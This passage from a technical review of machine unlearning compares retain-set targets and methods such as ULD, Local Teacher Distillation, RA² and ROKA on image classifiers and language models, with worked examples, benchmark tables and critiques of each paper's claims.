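$$\sum_k p_0(k\mid x)\log\frac{p_0(k\mid x)}{p_\theta(k\mid x)}$$

This loss differs from the general formula only by a constant, so it trains the model in the same way. It is zero when unlearning begins. Once forgetting has shifted the model's predictions, it pushes them back toward the original model's. This can undo damage, but it also preserves the original model's mistakes.

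Training the repaired model on the original model's outputs can also preserve traces of the target. Suppose a classifier has to forget horses, and the original model rates one photograph of a donkey as 60% donkey, 30% horse and 10% deer. Training on those outputs teaches the repaired model to keep assigning some probability to "horse", which a model retrained without any horses would not do.

Self-distillation uses the model's own predictions. If the target equals the current prediction exactly, the gradient above is zero and nothing happens, so the method has to change the prediction in some way or take it from an earlier step. One simple version treats the model's top answer as if it were the label:

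$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k p_\theta(k\mid x)$$

ROKA reinforces the target's neighbours through self-distillation, which trains the model on its own current predictions. This needs no labels, but it can reinforce errors that forgetting has already introduced. If forgetting has changed the prediction for a donkey to 35% donkey and 60% deer, self-distillation makes the model more certain of deer. Training on the true label or the model's original output would move the prediction back towards donkey.

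The last target is the original model's internal representation. If $h_\theta^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\left\lVert h_\theta^{(\ell)}(x) - h_{\theta_0}^{(\ell)}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. Like the KL loss, it preserves the original model's mistakes. It also preserves information that the model's answer happens not to reveal, because two different internal states can lead to the same answer. If the layers above $\ell$ stay frozen, an exact match at layer $\ell$ guarantees the original output.

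### True labels against the original outputs

Ji and colleagues compared the two most common targets on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented writers with 20 questions and answers about each. The model first learns about all the writers and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. One set of runs used gradient ascent, and another used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler related method whose updates get weaker as the model forgets. The table gives the benchmark's combined score for retained knowledge, which was 0.62 before unlearning.

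| Removal | Retain target | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | None | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | True labels | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gradient ascent | Original outputs | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| NPO | None | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| NPO | True labels | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| NPO | Original outputs | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Training on true labels did clearly better than training on the original outputs in the largest deletion, and it also produced models closer to the retrained reference on the forget set. The original outputs did slightly better in the 5% deletion. When Ji and colleagues made models unlearn text from the Harry Potter books instead, true labels gave higher accuracy on general benchmarks with gradient ascent and NPO, but lower accuracy with a third removal method.

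TOFU is a poor test of the difference between these targets. The original model already reproduces the retained answers almost word for word, so its outputs and the true labels are nearly the same training targets. Some of the gaps may be due to chance, since Ji and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to the random seed. The choice of removal method mattered at least as much as the choice of target.

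Since neither target protects knowledge outside the retain set, Ji and colleagues propose leaving the original weights alone. Their method, ULD, trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set and to give every word equal probability on retained text. It then subtracts a multiple of the assistant's raw scores from the original model's:

$$z_{\text{unlearned}} = z_{\text{original}} - \alpha z_{\text{assistant}}$$

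ULD subtracts an assistant model's scores from the original model's. On a question about a forgotten writer, the assistant gives the right answer a high score, which cancels the original's. On other questions it scores every option equally, so the subtraction changes nothing. This equal-probability target is the same for any retained text, so it generalises more easily than a target that requires knowing the answer. ULD kept the retained-knowledge score at 0.62 in all three deletions, but it needed paraphrased and altered copies of the forget set to work well. Without them, the score in the largest deletion fell to 0.53. The original weights also still contain the forgotten knowledge, so anyone who has them can recover it by skipping the subtraction.

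### How gradient ascent spreads damage to neighbours

Dolgova and Stich argue that a bad target on the forget set keeps damaging its neighbours even when the target on the retain set is good. They support this with simple models in which they can calculate the damage exactly.

In linear regression, as described earlier, the damage to a retained example $x_q$ grows with the square of its overlap with the forget example $x_f$. It also grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$, because each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error on the forget example by $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. The full expression for the expected extra squared error is

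$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2\sigma^2 + O_p(1/n)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data and the last term vanishes as the number of examples $n$ grows.

If every feature vector has length one, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two examples. The damage to a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 is then $0.81/0.09 = 9$ times the damage to one with a cosine of 0.3. With $\eta=0.05$ and ten steps (values chosen for illustration), the extra errors are about $2.06\sigma^2$ and $0.23\sigma^2$. The retrained model's expected error is about $\sigma^2$, so the error roughly triples on the first example and rises by less than a quarter on the second. Stopping earlier would reduce both extra errors but leave their ratio at nine.

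The proof assumes a single deleted example, a truly linear relationship, Gaussian features and noise, and more examples than features. A neural network meets none of these conditions exactly. Still, when Dolgova and Stich removed the nines from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits whose representations were closer to those of the nines lost more accuracy.

### What fine-tuning on retained data leaves unrepaired

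Random labelling is another common way to forget. It trains the model towards randomly chosen labels on the forget set. Dolgova and Stich analyse it in logistic regression with two classes, where a score of zero means that the model considers them equally likely. Leaving aside the usual penalty on large weights, the score of a retained example $x_q$ changes by

$$\alpha_q^\top\left(z_T^{(F)}-z_0^{(F)}\right), \qquad \alpha_q=(X_FX_F^\top)^{-1}X_Fx_q$$

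Here $z_0^{(F)}$ and $z_T^{(F)}$ are the scores of the forget examples before and after, and the rows of $X_F$ are their features. The weights $\alpha_q$ describe the part of $x_q$ that a combination of forget examples can reproduce. A retained example's score therefore changes with the scores of the forget examples it overlaps with.

The obvious remedy is to train on the true labels of all the retained data at the same time. Dolgova and Stich prove that this brings every retained training example back into agreement with the retrained reference, but not new examples close to the forget set. Random labels average out to a score of zero, so the model has to give the right scores on the retained examples and zero on the forgotten ones. If a new example is a mixture of both kinds, $x_q=X_R^\top v_R+X_F^\top v_F$, its final score is

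$$\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}},x_q\rangle-\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}},X_F^\top v_F\rangle$$

The forgotten part contributes nothing, although the retrained model would have given it a score based on what it learned from the retained data.

A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the only retained example is $(1,0)$, with a score of 4, and the forget example is $(0.8,0.6)$. The smallest weights that fit the retained example are $(4,0)$, so the retrained model gives the forget example a score of 3.2. Random labels with fine-tuning require a score of 4 on the retained example and 0 on the forget example, so the repaired model's weights are about $(4,-5.33)$. Both models assign 98% probability to the retained example's label. For a new example made of one-tenth of the retained example and nine-tenths of the forget example, the retrained model's score is 3.28, or 96% probability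 for that label, while the repaired model's is 0.4, or 60%.

The theorem requires the model to have at least as many features as examples, so that it can fit every example at once. It also assumes linearly independent examples, training to convergence with a vanishing penalty on large weights, and a retrained model that uses the smallest weights that fit its data. The gradient ascent result required the opposite, more examples than features, so the two results do not form one theory. The theorem also covers only fine-tuning combined with random labels, so it does not show that fine-tuning alone harms neighbours.

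### Local Teacher Distillation

If the trouble comes from an arbitrary target on the forget set, the best replacement would be whatever the retrained model would answer there. Nobody has those answers without retraining. Local Teacher Distillation, the method that Dolgova and Stich propose, estimates them with a small network trained on retained neighbours. For the half of the couch photographs that they deleted from CIFAR-100, it works as follows:

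1. Run the original classifier, a 56-layer network called ResNet-56, on all the training photographs and record the features from its next-to-last layer.
2. Average the features of the deleted couches and select the 1,000 retained photographs with the highest cosine similarity to that average.
3. Train a new eight-layer network, ResNet-8, on those photographs with their true labels until it classifies 99% of them correctly.
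4. Run the ResNet-8 on the deleted couches. For each one, keep the three highest class probabilities and rescale them to sum to one.
5. Train the ResNet-56 for 20 passes on the true labels of the retained photographs and on these estimated probabilities for the deleted ones.

The final step minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\beta\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_k g_k(x)\log p_\theta(k\mid x)$$

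where $D_r$ and $D_f$ are the retain and forget sets, $g_k(x)$ is the small network's probability for class $k$, and $\beta=2$. The small network never sees a deleted couch, yet it recognised 47.9% of them, almost exactly the retrained model's 47.4%.

Dolgova and Stich compared the method with six others, averaging over five runs. SalUn applies random labels but changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. AMUN trains on copies of the forgotten images, altered slightly so that the original model misclassifies them. The goal is to match the first row, so a higher number is not always better.

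| Method | Deleted couches | Kept couches | Unseen couches | All unseen photographs | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrained reference | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 72.1 | 1,559 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning removal | 79.0 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 67.6 | 159 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 | 154 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 | 30 |
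| SalUn | 67.2 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 67.9 | 361 |
| AMUN | 67.4 | 87.0 | 54.4 | 72.6 | 171 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 | 227 |

Local Teacher Distillation came closest to the reference on both the deleted and the kept couches, and took about a seventh as long as retraining. Averaged over the three couch columns, it was 4.9 points from the reference, compared with 12.4 for AMUN, the next best.

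The method did less well on unseen couches, even though the theorem is about new examples near the forget set. Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks. In all six classes, the method left accuracy on unseen photographs of the affected class 4.6 to 12.9 points below the reference. AMUN was closer to the reference in every class, but it also forgot less in every class, so part of its advantage may reflect weaker removal. Even so, the local teacher reduced but did not eliminate the damage near the forget set.

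In a further test, when the small network trained on 1,000 random retained photographs instead of the nearest ones, the repaired model recognised only 20.0% of the deleted couches and 37.6% of the unseen ones. Accuracy on the kept couches did not fall (97.6%). Choosing neighbours therefore helps the model match the reference on deleted and unseen couches, but another part of the method must protect accuracy on the kept couches, such as training on their true labels or the choice of optimiser.

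Averaging the neighbours' labels directly, without the small network, also worked less well. With 1,000 neighbours, the repaired model still recognised 67.1% of the deleted couches. The repair failed when the teacher trained on the same neighbours but used the original classifier's features as input. That teacher recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, and the repaired model then recognised 99.4%. The original classifier had trained on those couches, so its features carried the forgotten information into the new targets. The same risk applies to any repair target that comes from the original model.

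Local Teacher Distillation works less well when few neighbours remain. After 90% of the couches were deleted, it recognised 75.6% of the remaining ones, compared with 98.8% for the retrained reference. Among the unlearning methods, only fine-tuning recognised more of them (92.0%), but it also recognised 60.2% of the deleted couches, compared with 17.2% for the reference. Averaged over the same three couch measures, Local Teacher Distillation was still the closest to the reference, at 12.5 points away, compared with 20.5 for AMUN.

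On three of the five additional classes, Local Teacher Distillation had the smallest average gap for the affected class. AMUN was slightly better on apples, and fine-tuning removal on roads. On photographs of house numbers, with a different type of network, Local Teacher Distillation again came closest on the affected digit after both the 50% and 90% deletions. After the 90% deletion, though, AMUN was closer overall, mainly because Local Teacher Distillation's result on a test for traces of the deleted images was further from the reference.

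The comparison with other methods depends partly on how Dolgova and Stich tuned them. They chose the setting that caused the most forgetting while keeping accuracy above 70% on the affected class and above 90% overall. That rule allows a lot of damage to the kept couches, so gentler settings might have made some of the other methods look better.

The experiments also cover only deletions from a single class, where one average can represent the whole forget set. Dolgova and Stich suggest grouping a more varied forget set into clusters and training a teacher for each, but they did not test this. The target is also suitable only for matching a retrained model, not for making the model stop recognising couches altogether.

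### Redirecting internal representations with RA²

A similar problem affects language models that have to forget dangerous knowledge. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has unlearned hazardous biology with RMU, which pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text towards a random vector. The model could still answer "What pigment gives plants their green color?", but it produced gibberish when a note before the question said that it appeared in a biosecurity review. The question was still harmless, but the note moved the model's internal state into the region that unlearning had disrupted.

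RA² gives those states a destination. Like Local Teacher Distillation, it replaces an arbitrary target on the forget set with one built from retained neighbours, but the neighbours are internal states rather than examples. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token at each layer. RA² collects these vectors from ordinary Wikipedia text at one layer and selects 5,000 of them as anchors, each time adding the vector furthest from those already chosen so that they cover a wide range. For a token in the forget set with state $u$, it finds the nearest anchors $r_j$ and minimises

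$$L_{\text{attr}}=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\alpha_j\left(1-\cos(u,r_j)\right), \qquad \alpha_j\propto e^{-(1-\cos(u,r_j))/\tau}$$

where $N(u)$ contains three anchors in the main experiment and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest one dominates. The anchors keep moving with the retained text as the model changes.

A retain term at a slightly higher layer applies the squared distance to the original representations, so the full objective is

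$$\lambda_{\text{attr}}L_{\text{attr}}+\lambda_{\text{ret}}\left\lVert h_\theta^{(\ell)}(x)-h_{\theta_0}^{(\ell)}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

In Zephyr-7B, one of the two models tested, RA² redirects the forget states at layer 7 and matches the retained states to the original model's at layer 8. Training changes weights only in layers 5 to 8, so when the retained states match at layer 8, the unchanged later layers produce the original answers.

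Ling and colleagues also offer a geometric argument. Let $d(u)$ be the distance from a forget state to the region that nearby retained states occupy, and $\delta$ the distance from the average of the chosen anchors to that region. If a step moves the state a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to that average, the new distance is at most

$$(1-\gamma)\,d(u)+\gamma\delta$$

The state therefore moves towards the retained region until the remaining distance is about $\delta$. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the anchors already lie close to the region. Real training also changes the weights rather than the state, which can move the state in other directions, so the evidence for RA² has to come from the experiments.

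### How RA² performs near the forgotten topic

Ling and colleagues measured removal with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security, and general ability with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They added material related to the forgotten topic to the MMLU questions in three separate tests, without changing the right answers. In the first, they replaced a wrong answer with a related term, such as "SARS-CoV-2" in a question about scars. In the second, they put a hazardous question and its answer before the harmless one. In the third, they added only the line "Context label: biosecurity risk", even to a question about accounting.

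The results are percentages, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU to make the removal harder to undo.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | MMLU | Related term added | After hazardous question | Biosecurity label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
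| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 64.1 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 53.1 |

On Zephyr, RMU and RA² remove about the same amount of biology knowledge and have nearly the same MMLU score. After a hazardous question, however, RMU's score falls to 29.5%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, while RA² scores 42.2%. On Qwen3, RA² removes more biology knowledge than RMU and scores higher on every MMLU test, but its score after a hazardous question is still 22 points below the original model's.

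With the biosecurity label, RA² scored 3.6 points above the original Zephyr. This is weak evidence of strengthening, because RA² scored 11 points below the original model in the same test on Qwen3, and there was no comparison with a model that received the same training on retained text without forgetting anything. Seven of the eight error ranges reported for RMU-LAT on Zephyr are identical to those for another baseline, probably because of a copying error, but the comparison with RMU does not depend on them.

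The best evidence for this choice of training target comes from an experiment by Ling and colleagues, who kept the strength of the forget term the same but pushed the states away from the anchors instead of towards them. Scores hardly changed on biology (29.5% against 29.3%) or MMLU (57.1% against 56.6%), but accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Two models can therefore score about the same on removal and general ability but behave very differently near the forgotten topic.

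The retain term is just as important. Without it, MMLU fell to 26.8%. Reducing its weight from 260 to 80 lowered MMLU by only about one point, to 55.3%, but lowered accuracy after a hazardous question to 29.3%. Using 512 anchors instead of 5,000 also lowered that accuracy, to 37.7%, presumably because fewer forget states had a suitable neighbour.

Multiple-choice scores can hide damage to the model's writing. When asked in a biosecurity context which blood cells carry oxygen, the RA² model correctly named red blood cells but wrote that they "containtain" haemoglobin, "a proteintein". The RMU model produced an unrelated sentence about an accident. Across 500 questions, each asked after a hazardous one, RA²'s written answers had a 21.0% word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 18.1% for RMU and 27.9% for the original model.

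RA² also had a smaller advantage on a different kind of removal. On MUSE-Books, which tests whether a model can forget passages and facts from books, RA² and RMU-LAT retained almost equal amounts of the forgotten knowledge (26.6 each). RMU-LAT kept slightly more of the other knowledge, scoring 56.8 against 55.4 for RA², and both fell well short of the retrained model's 69.1. Ling and colleagues did not report the tests with nearby context for this benchmark, so these results do not show whether RA² still protects harmless questions close to the removed text.

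## Reinforcing neighbours while forgetting: the ROKA method

In *ROKA*, Shin, Tapia and colleagues (2026) combine removal and repair in every training step. Each step makes the model worse at one example of the target and trains it on that example's nearest neighbours. They call the damage that removal does to related knowledge "knowledge contamination". They are partly concerned about security, because someone could request a harmless-looking deletion to weaken the model on a different class that matters for safety.

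Shin and colleagues demonstrate the damage on CLIP, which they use to match pictures to class names. When they used gradient ascent to make it forget the cats in CIFAR-10, accuracy on dogs fell by almost 60%. Making it forget trucks lowered accuracy on five other classes by 25% to 58%. Accuracy on some classes rose, which Shin and colleagues call an illusion. After forgetting cats, the model labelled many dogs as horses, and predicting "horse" more often also raises accuracy on real horses.

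ROKA's remedy for this damage is "neural healing". Shin and colleagues claim a theoretical guarantee that it preserves retained knowledge, and they report that it can raise accuracy on the retained classes above the original model's.

### Contribution, influence and leverage

The theory treats a network as a hierarchy in which small pieces of knowledge combine into larger ones. Each component has a weight $w_i$, and the components that feed the same higher-level unit form a group with total weight $W$. A component's contribution is its share of the group:

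$$C_i=\frac{w_i}{W}$$

Suppose a unit for hoofed animals draws on components for horses, donkeys and deer, with contributions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. In the theory, these contributions are probabilities, so when hoofed-animal knowledge is active, there is a 20% chance it comes from the horse component.

Two further quantities describe how much a change to one component matters:

$$\text{Influence}_i=-\log W, \qquad \text{Leverage}_i=\frac{-\log W}{w_i}$$

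Here the weights across a whole level add up to one. If the hoofed-animal group has a tenth of that weight, every component in it has an influence of about 2.3. The horse component's weight is then 0.02, which gives it a leverage of 115, while the donkey component's weight is 0.05, which gives it a leverage of 46. The idea is that the same absolute change is a larger relative change for a small component, so small foundational components are more fragile.

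Shin and colleagues also show that average influence is the same whichever lower level one starts from. This follows from the definitions, since averaging $-\log W$ over all components, weighted by $w_i$, gives $-\sum_j W_j\log W_j$. This is the entropy of the higher level, which does not depend on how each group is divided.

"Knowledge destruction" occurs when a small change to a component shifts the model's output too far. Their condition for it is

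$$c\cdot\text{Leverage}_i\cdot\left|\frac{\Delta w_i}{w_i}\right|>\tau$$

where $\Delta w_i$ is the change, $c$ a constant that depends on the model, and $\tau$ the largest acceptable shift, measured by KL divergence. Contamination is the same event in knowledge that the model should keep, as when forgetting horses pushes donkeys over the threshold.

This captures the intuition about shared weights, but it explains less than the linear models of Dolgova and Stich, which predict how much each neighbour will degrade. Shin and colleagues give no values for $c$ or $\tau$ and no way to measure them, so the condition cannot be used to predict which classes are at risk. They also assert the link between leverage and KL divergence without deriving it. For small changes, KL divergence normally grows with the square of the change rather than linearly.

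### Sharing out the removed weight

The ideal version of neural healing has three steps. It sets the target component's weight to zero, identifies the siblings that feed the same higher-level unit, and divides the lost weight among them in proportion to what they already had. If $W_s$ is the siblings' total weight, each sibling $j$ gains

$$\Delta w_j=w_i\,\frac{w_j}{W_s}$$

In the example, the procedure removes the horse component's 0.2, leaving donkey at 0.5 and deer at 0.3, a total of 0.8. The donkey component gains $0.2\times0.5/0.8=0.125$ and rises to 0.625. The deer component gains $0.2\times0.3/0.8=0.075$ and rises to 0.375, which brings the total back to one.

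This is ordinary renormalisation. Dividing 0.5 and 0.3 by 0.8 gives the same answer, just as one updates the odds in a race after a runner drops out. The donkey and deer components keep their five-to-three ratio, and neither gains any new information about donkeys or deer.

Conserving the total does not conserve accuracy either. Suppose the unit multiplies each weight by how active its component is, adds the results, and reports a hoofed animal if the score exceeds 0.5. A picture of a zebra activates the horse component fully, the donkey component at 0.4 and the deer component at 0.5. Before removal it scores

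$$0.2\times1+0.5\times0.4+0.3\times0.5=0.55$$

and the unit correctly reports a hoofed animal. After healing, the score is $0.625\times0.4+0.375\times0.5\approx0.44$, so the unit misses the zebra. Healing still helped a little, since removal alone would have left a score of 0.35. But it can also create new mistakes. A rabbit whose long ears activate only the donkey component, at 0.9, used to score 0.45 and now scores 0.56, so the unit reports a hoofed animal.

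In general, healing changes the score by

$$w_i(\bar a_s-a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of the removed component and $\bar a_s$ the weighted average activity of its siblings. The output stays the same only if the siblings respond to a picture as strongly, on average, as the removed component did. That is likely for pictures that activate the whole group evenly, and unlikely for those that depended on the target's own features, which are the ones most in need of repair.

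Real networks pose a further problem because contributions can be negative. For example, two siblings of 0.5 and −0.49 add up to 0.01. Reallocating a weight of 0.2 between them multiplies both by 21, giving 10.5 and −10.29. The total is correct at 0.21, but the unit is now very sensitive to small changes in either sibling.

So the guarantee covers the sum of the weights in a group. Concluding from this that knowledge is preserved would require a theorem about outputs, which Shin and colleagues do not provide.

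### From the ideal procedure to a loss

Shin and colleagues do not apply this procedure to real networks. They call a direct implementation "computationally infeasible" because each piece of knowledge is spread across millions of weights, so there is no single horse component to delete. Estimating how much every weight contributes to every example would take about as much computation as partial retraining.

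They substitute an ordinary training loss. In the targeted version, where the forget set is a named class, each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the full dataset.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives to the target class on each example.
3. Pick one example at random, with chances proportional to those probabilities. This is the example to forget.
4. Calculate a contribution map for every example in the batch, and take those with the maps nearest to the forget example's as its siblings.
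5. Record the model's current top answer for each sibling.
6. Update the weights to raise the loss on the forget example and lower it on the siblings.

Step 3 concentrates the effort on examples that the model still recognises. For the contribution maps in step 4, ROKA multiplies each input feature $x_i$ by the gradient of the output $f$:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

If $f$ is a weighted sum of the features, $R_i$ is the amount that feature $i$ adds to the score. Two pictures therefore count as siblings when the same features largely determine the model's answers for both. KARU instead measures closeness by the distance between representations. Shin and colleagues justify the formula by its connection to layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides each unit's score among the units that produced it.

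The update maximises

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=L_{\text{forget}}-\alpha L_{\text{heal}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ is the cross-entropy on the forget example with the target class as its label, and $L_{\text{heal}}$ is the cross-entropy on the siblings with the model's own top answers as labels. The healing factor $\alpha$ balances the two. Maximising this expression is the same as minimising $-L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{heal}}$, so ROKA has the standard form of gradient ascent with a retain term. It differs from other methods of this form by choosing new retained examples at every step and labelling them by self-distillation.

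The theoretical guarantee does not hold after this substitution. In the theory, siblings are components inside the network, but in the algorithm they are other examples in the batch. The theory reinforces each sibling in proportion to its contribution. The algorithm uses contributions only to select the siblings, and although Shin and colleagues describe a "contribution-weighted loss", their pseudocode does not weight the loss by contribution. The algorithm also has no step that keeps any total constant. The theory may have inspired a useful method, but the evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

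The loss also gives reason for caution, because healing responds mainly after damage has begun. Gradient ascent pushes down the target's score with a force of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model still gives the target. This force grows as forgetting proceeds, from 0.1 when $p$ is 90% to 0.99 when $p$ is 1%. A sibling pulls back with a force of $\alpha(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of its top answer. That force is only $0.05\alpha$ when $q$ is 95%, and it reaches $0.4\alpha$ once $q$ has dropped to 60%.

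### Siblings that belong to the target

The pseudocode does not filter siblings by label. If the forget example is a horse, its nearest neighbours may well be other horses, and as long as the model still recognises them, the healing term trains it to call them horses. When the forget example and its siblings are so alike that they have the same gradient $g$, the combined gradient for the minimised loss is

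$$-g+\alpha g=-(1-\alpha)g$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, forgetting proceeds at half strength. With $\alpha=1$ it stops, and with a larger $\alpha$ the model learns the target better than before.

How often this happens depends on the batch. Shin and colleagues do not report the batch size, the number of siblings or the value of $\alpha$. A random batch of 64 from CIFAR-10 would contain about six pictures of the target, enough to fill much of the sibling set. A batch of 64 from CIFAR-100 would contain 0.64 on average, and about 53% of batches would contain none. The algorithm would then have to use a picture from another class as its forget example. This does little harm, since it only makes the model less likely to mistake, say, a cow for a horse.

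The non-targeted version, which is for requests to forget whatever a set of unlabelled examples shows, has a more serious form of the same problem. Before training, the algorithm records the original model's top answer for every example in the forget set and averages the examples' contribution maps into a "fingerprint" of the unwanted knowledge. At each step, it draws a batch from the forget set, picks the example whose map is most similar to the fingerprint, and uses that example's nearest neighbours in the batch as siblings. It then raises the loss on the chosen example and lowers it on the siblings, using the recorded answers for both.

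Unlike in the targeted version, the labels are fixed in advance, so damage during forgetting cannot corrupt them. But every sibling comes from the forget set. If the set contains only horses, the algorithm pushes the most typical horse away from "horse" and trains the model to recognise the others. It can reinforce related knowledge only if the forget set includes some. A simple correction would be to draw the siblings from a separate retain set, or at least to discard any sibling whose recorded answer matches the forget example's.

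### Under-healing and over-healing

Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement can be too weak or too strong, especially when the training data are uneven. They consider under-healing, where the reinforcement is too weak to make up for the damage, more likely in the non-targeted version, where a small or biased forget set gives a misleading fingerprint. Retained classes then still lose accuracy, though perhaps less than without healing.

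Over-healing means reinforcement exceeds the damage and leaves related classes stronger than they were. Shin and colleagues think this could be useful, since stronger neighbours would make the model more robust. But they warn that poorly chosen siblings could strengthen unintended biases or create new security weaknesses, and recommend collecting the retain data carefully. This advice doesn't apply to the non-targeted version as written, since it uses no retain data.

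Shin and colleagues give no measure of under-healing or over-healing. One could define under-healing as accuracy below the retrained reference on adjacent classes and over-healing as accuracy above it, but they did not train that reference. They also did not vary $\alpha$, the most obvious way to produce both effects on purpose.

Training CLIP without labels carries a similar risk of strengthening the wrong thing. Ali, Arora and Khan (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Pseudo-Labeling with Neighborhood-Aware Consistency for Unsupervised Adaptation*, note that CLIP's answers are often wrong on difficult images, and that errors accumulate when training treats those answers as labels. CLIP's confidence does not reliably indicate which answers are wrong. Their method gives a label full weight only if the image resembles the average image of its assigned class more than images from other classes. It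 weights the rejected labels by how well they agree with similar images. ROKA trains on all its siblings' answers without any such check.

### Results on image classifiers

Shin and colleagues tested four image models on two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). Two of the models, DeiT-tiny and ViT-base, are conventional classifiers, tested on the classes they were trained to recognise. The other two are versions of CLIP used as zero-shot classifiers, which choose among class names without training on labelled examples of those classes. For each model and dataset, the researchers removed ten randomly selected classes and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in percent for the targeted version.

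| Model | Dataset | All classes before | Target before | Target after | Retained classes after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeiT-tiny | CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 0.1 | 72.4 |
| DeiT-tiny | Tiny-ImageNet | 67.6 | 73.2 | 1.2 | 65.0 |
| ViT-base | CIFAR-100 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 15.9 | 88.4 |
| ViT-base | Tiny-ImageNet | 87.3 | 88.6 | 19.4 | 86.6 |
| CLIP-base | CIFAR-100 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
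| CLIP-base | Tiny-ImageNet | 49.5 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| CLIP-large | CIFAR-100 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 0.0 | 84.3 |
| CLIP-large | Tiny-ImageNet | 67.0 | 68.4 | 1.0 | 81.0 |

Targeted ROKA worked well on the conventional classifiers. DeiT-tiny forgot its target classes almost completely and lost only two to three points of accuracy elsewhere. ViT-base lost about one point, but it still recognised 16% to 19% of the target pictures, so its smaller loss may be partly due to weaker forgetting.

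The CLIP results are more surprising. Retained accuracy rose by 26 points on CIFAR-100 for the smaller model, and by 19 and 14 points for the larger one. Shin and colleagues write that ROKA "consistently enhances" the retained classes in CLIP, but their table shows that CLIP-base lost almost five points on Tiny-ImageNet.

The non-targeted version did worse. It lowered retained accuracy in all eight tests, with the largest drop, from 75.3% to 65.0%, for DeiT-tiny on CIFAR-100. It also forgot less of the target, leaving between 8% and 24% in seven of the tests and 51% for DeiT-tiny on Tiny-ImageNet. This would be expected if the target's siblings were counteracting the forgetting, though the experiments do not isolate that cause.

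Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The paper's table lists ViT-base's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet as 87.3% before targeted removal and 90.7% before non-targeted removal. Both are supposed to be starting values, but the 3.4-point gap between them is larger than most of the losses that Shin and colleagues call negligible, and they report no error ranges.

The same tests contain no results for gradient ascent or any other method, so the comparison with gradient ascent relies on curves of accuracy over 200 training steps. Under gradient ascent, accuracy on retained data fell continuously as the target was forgotten. Targeted ROKA forgot the target just as clearly, while retained accuracy rose above its starting level. Non-targeted ROKA was steadier than gradient ascent. These curves are reasonable evidence that healing limits damage compared with unprotected ascent. A fairer comparison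 would be with gradient ascent combined with ordinary rehearsal of random retained examples.

Such a comparison would also test whether the siblings matter. They may matter less than the theory suggests. *GONE* (2026) reports that, in a language-model method that reinforces linked facts, replacing 80% of the neighbours with random entities left the score for retained knowledge about the same (0.894 compared with 0.882).

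### The language models barely forgot

Shin and colleagues also applied targeted ROKA to two small Llama models. They again selected ten targets at random, from the subjects covered by the MMLU exam questions.

| Model | Target subjects before | Target subjects after | All subjects before | Other subjects after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 25.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 52.2 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

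The larger model's accuracy on the subjects it was supposed to forget fell by only 0.7 points. The ROKA paper describes the model's performance on other subjects as exceptional preservation, and it did stay the same to the second decimal place, but a method that did nothing would have scored about as well on retention. A second reported score shows the same pattern, with a fall from 63.7% to 62.7% on the target subjects.

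The smaller model's result is even less informative. It scored 25.7% on the target subjects, about the same as guessing among four answers, so by this measure it had almost nothing to forget.

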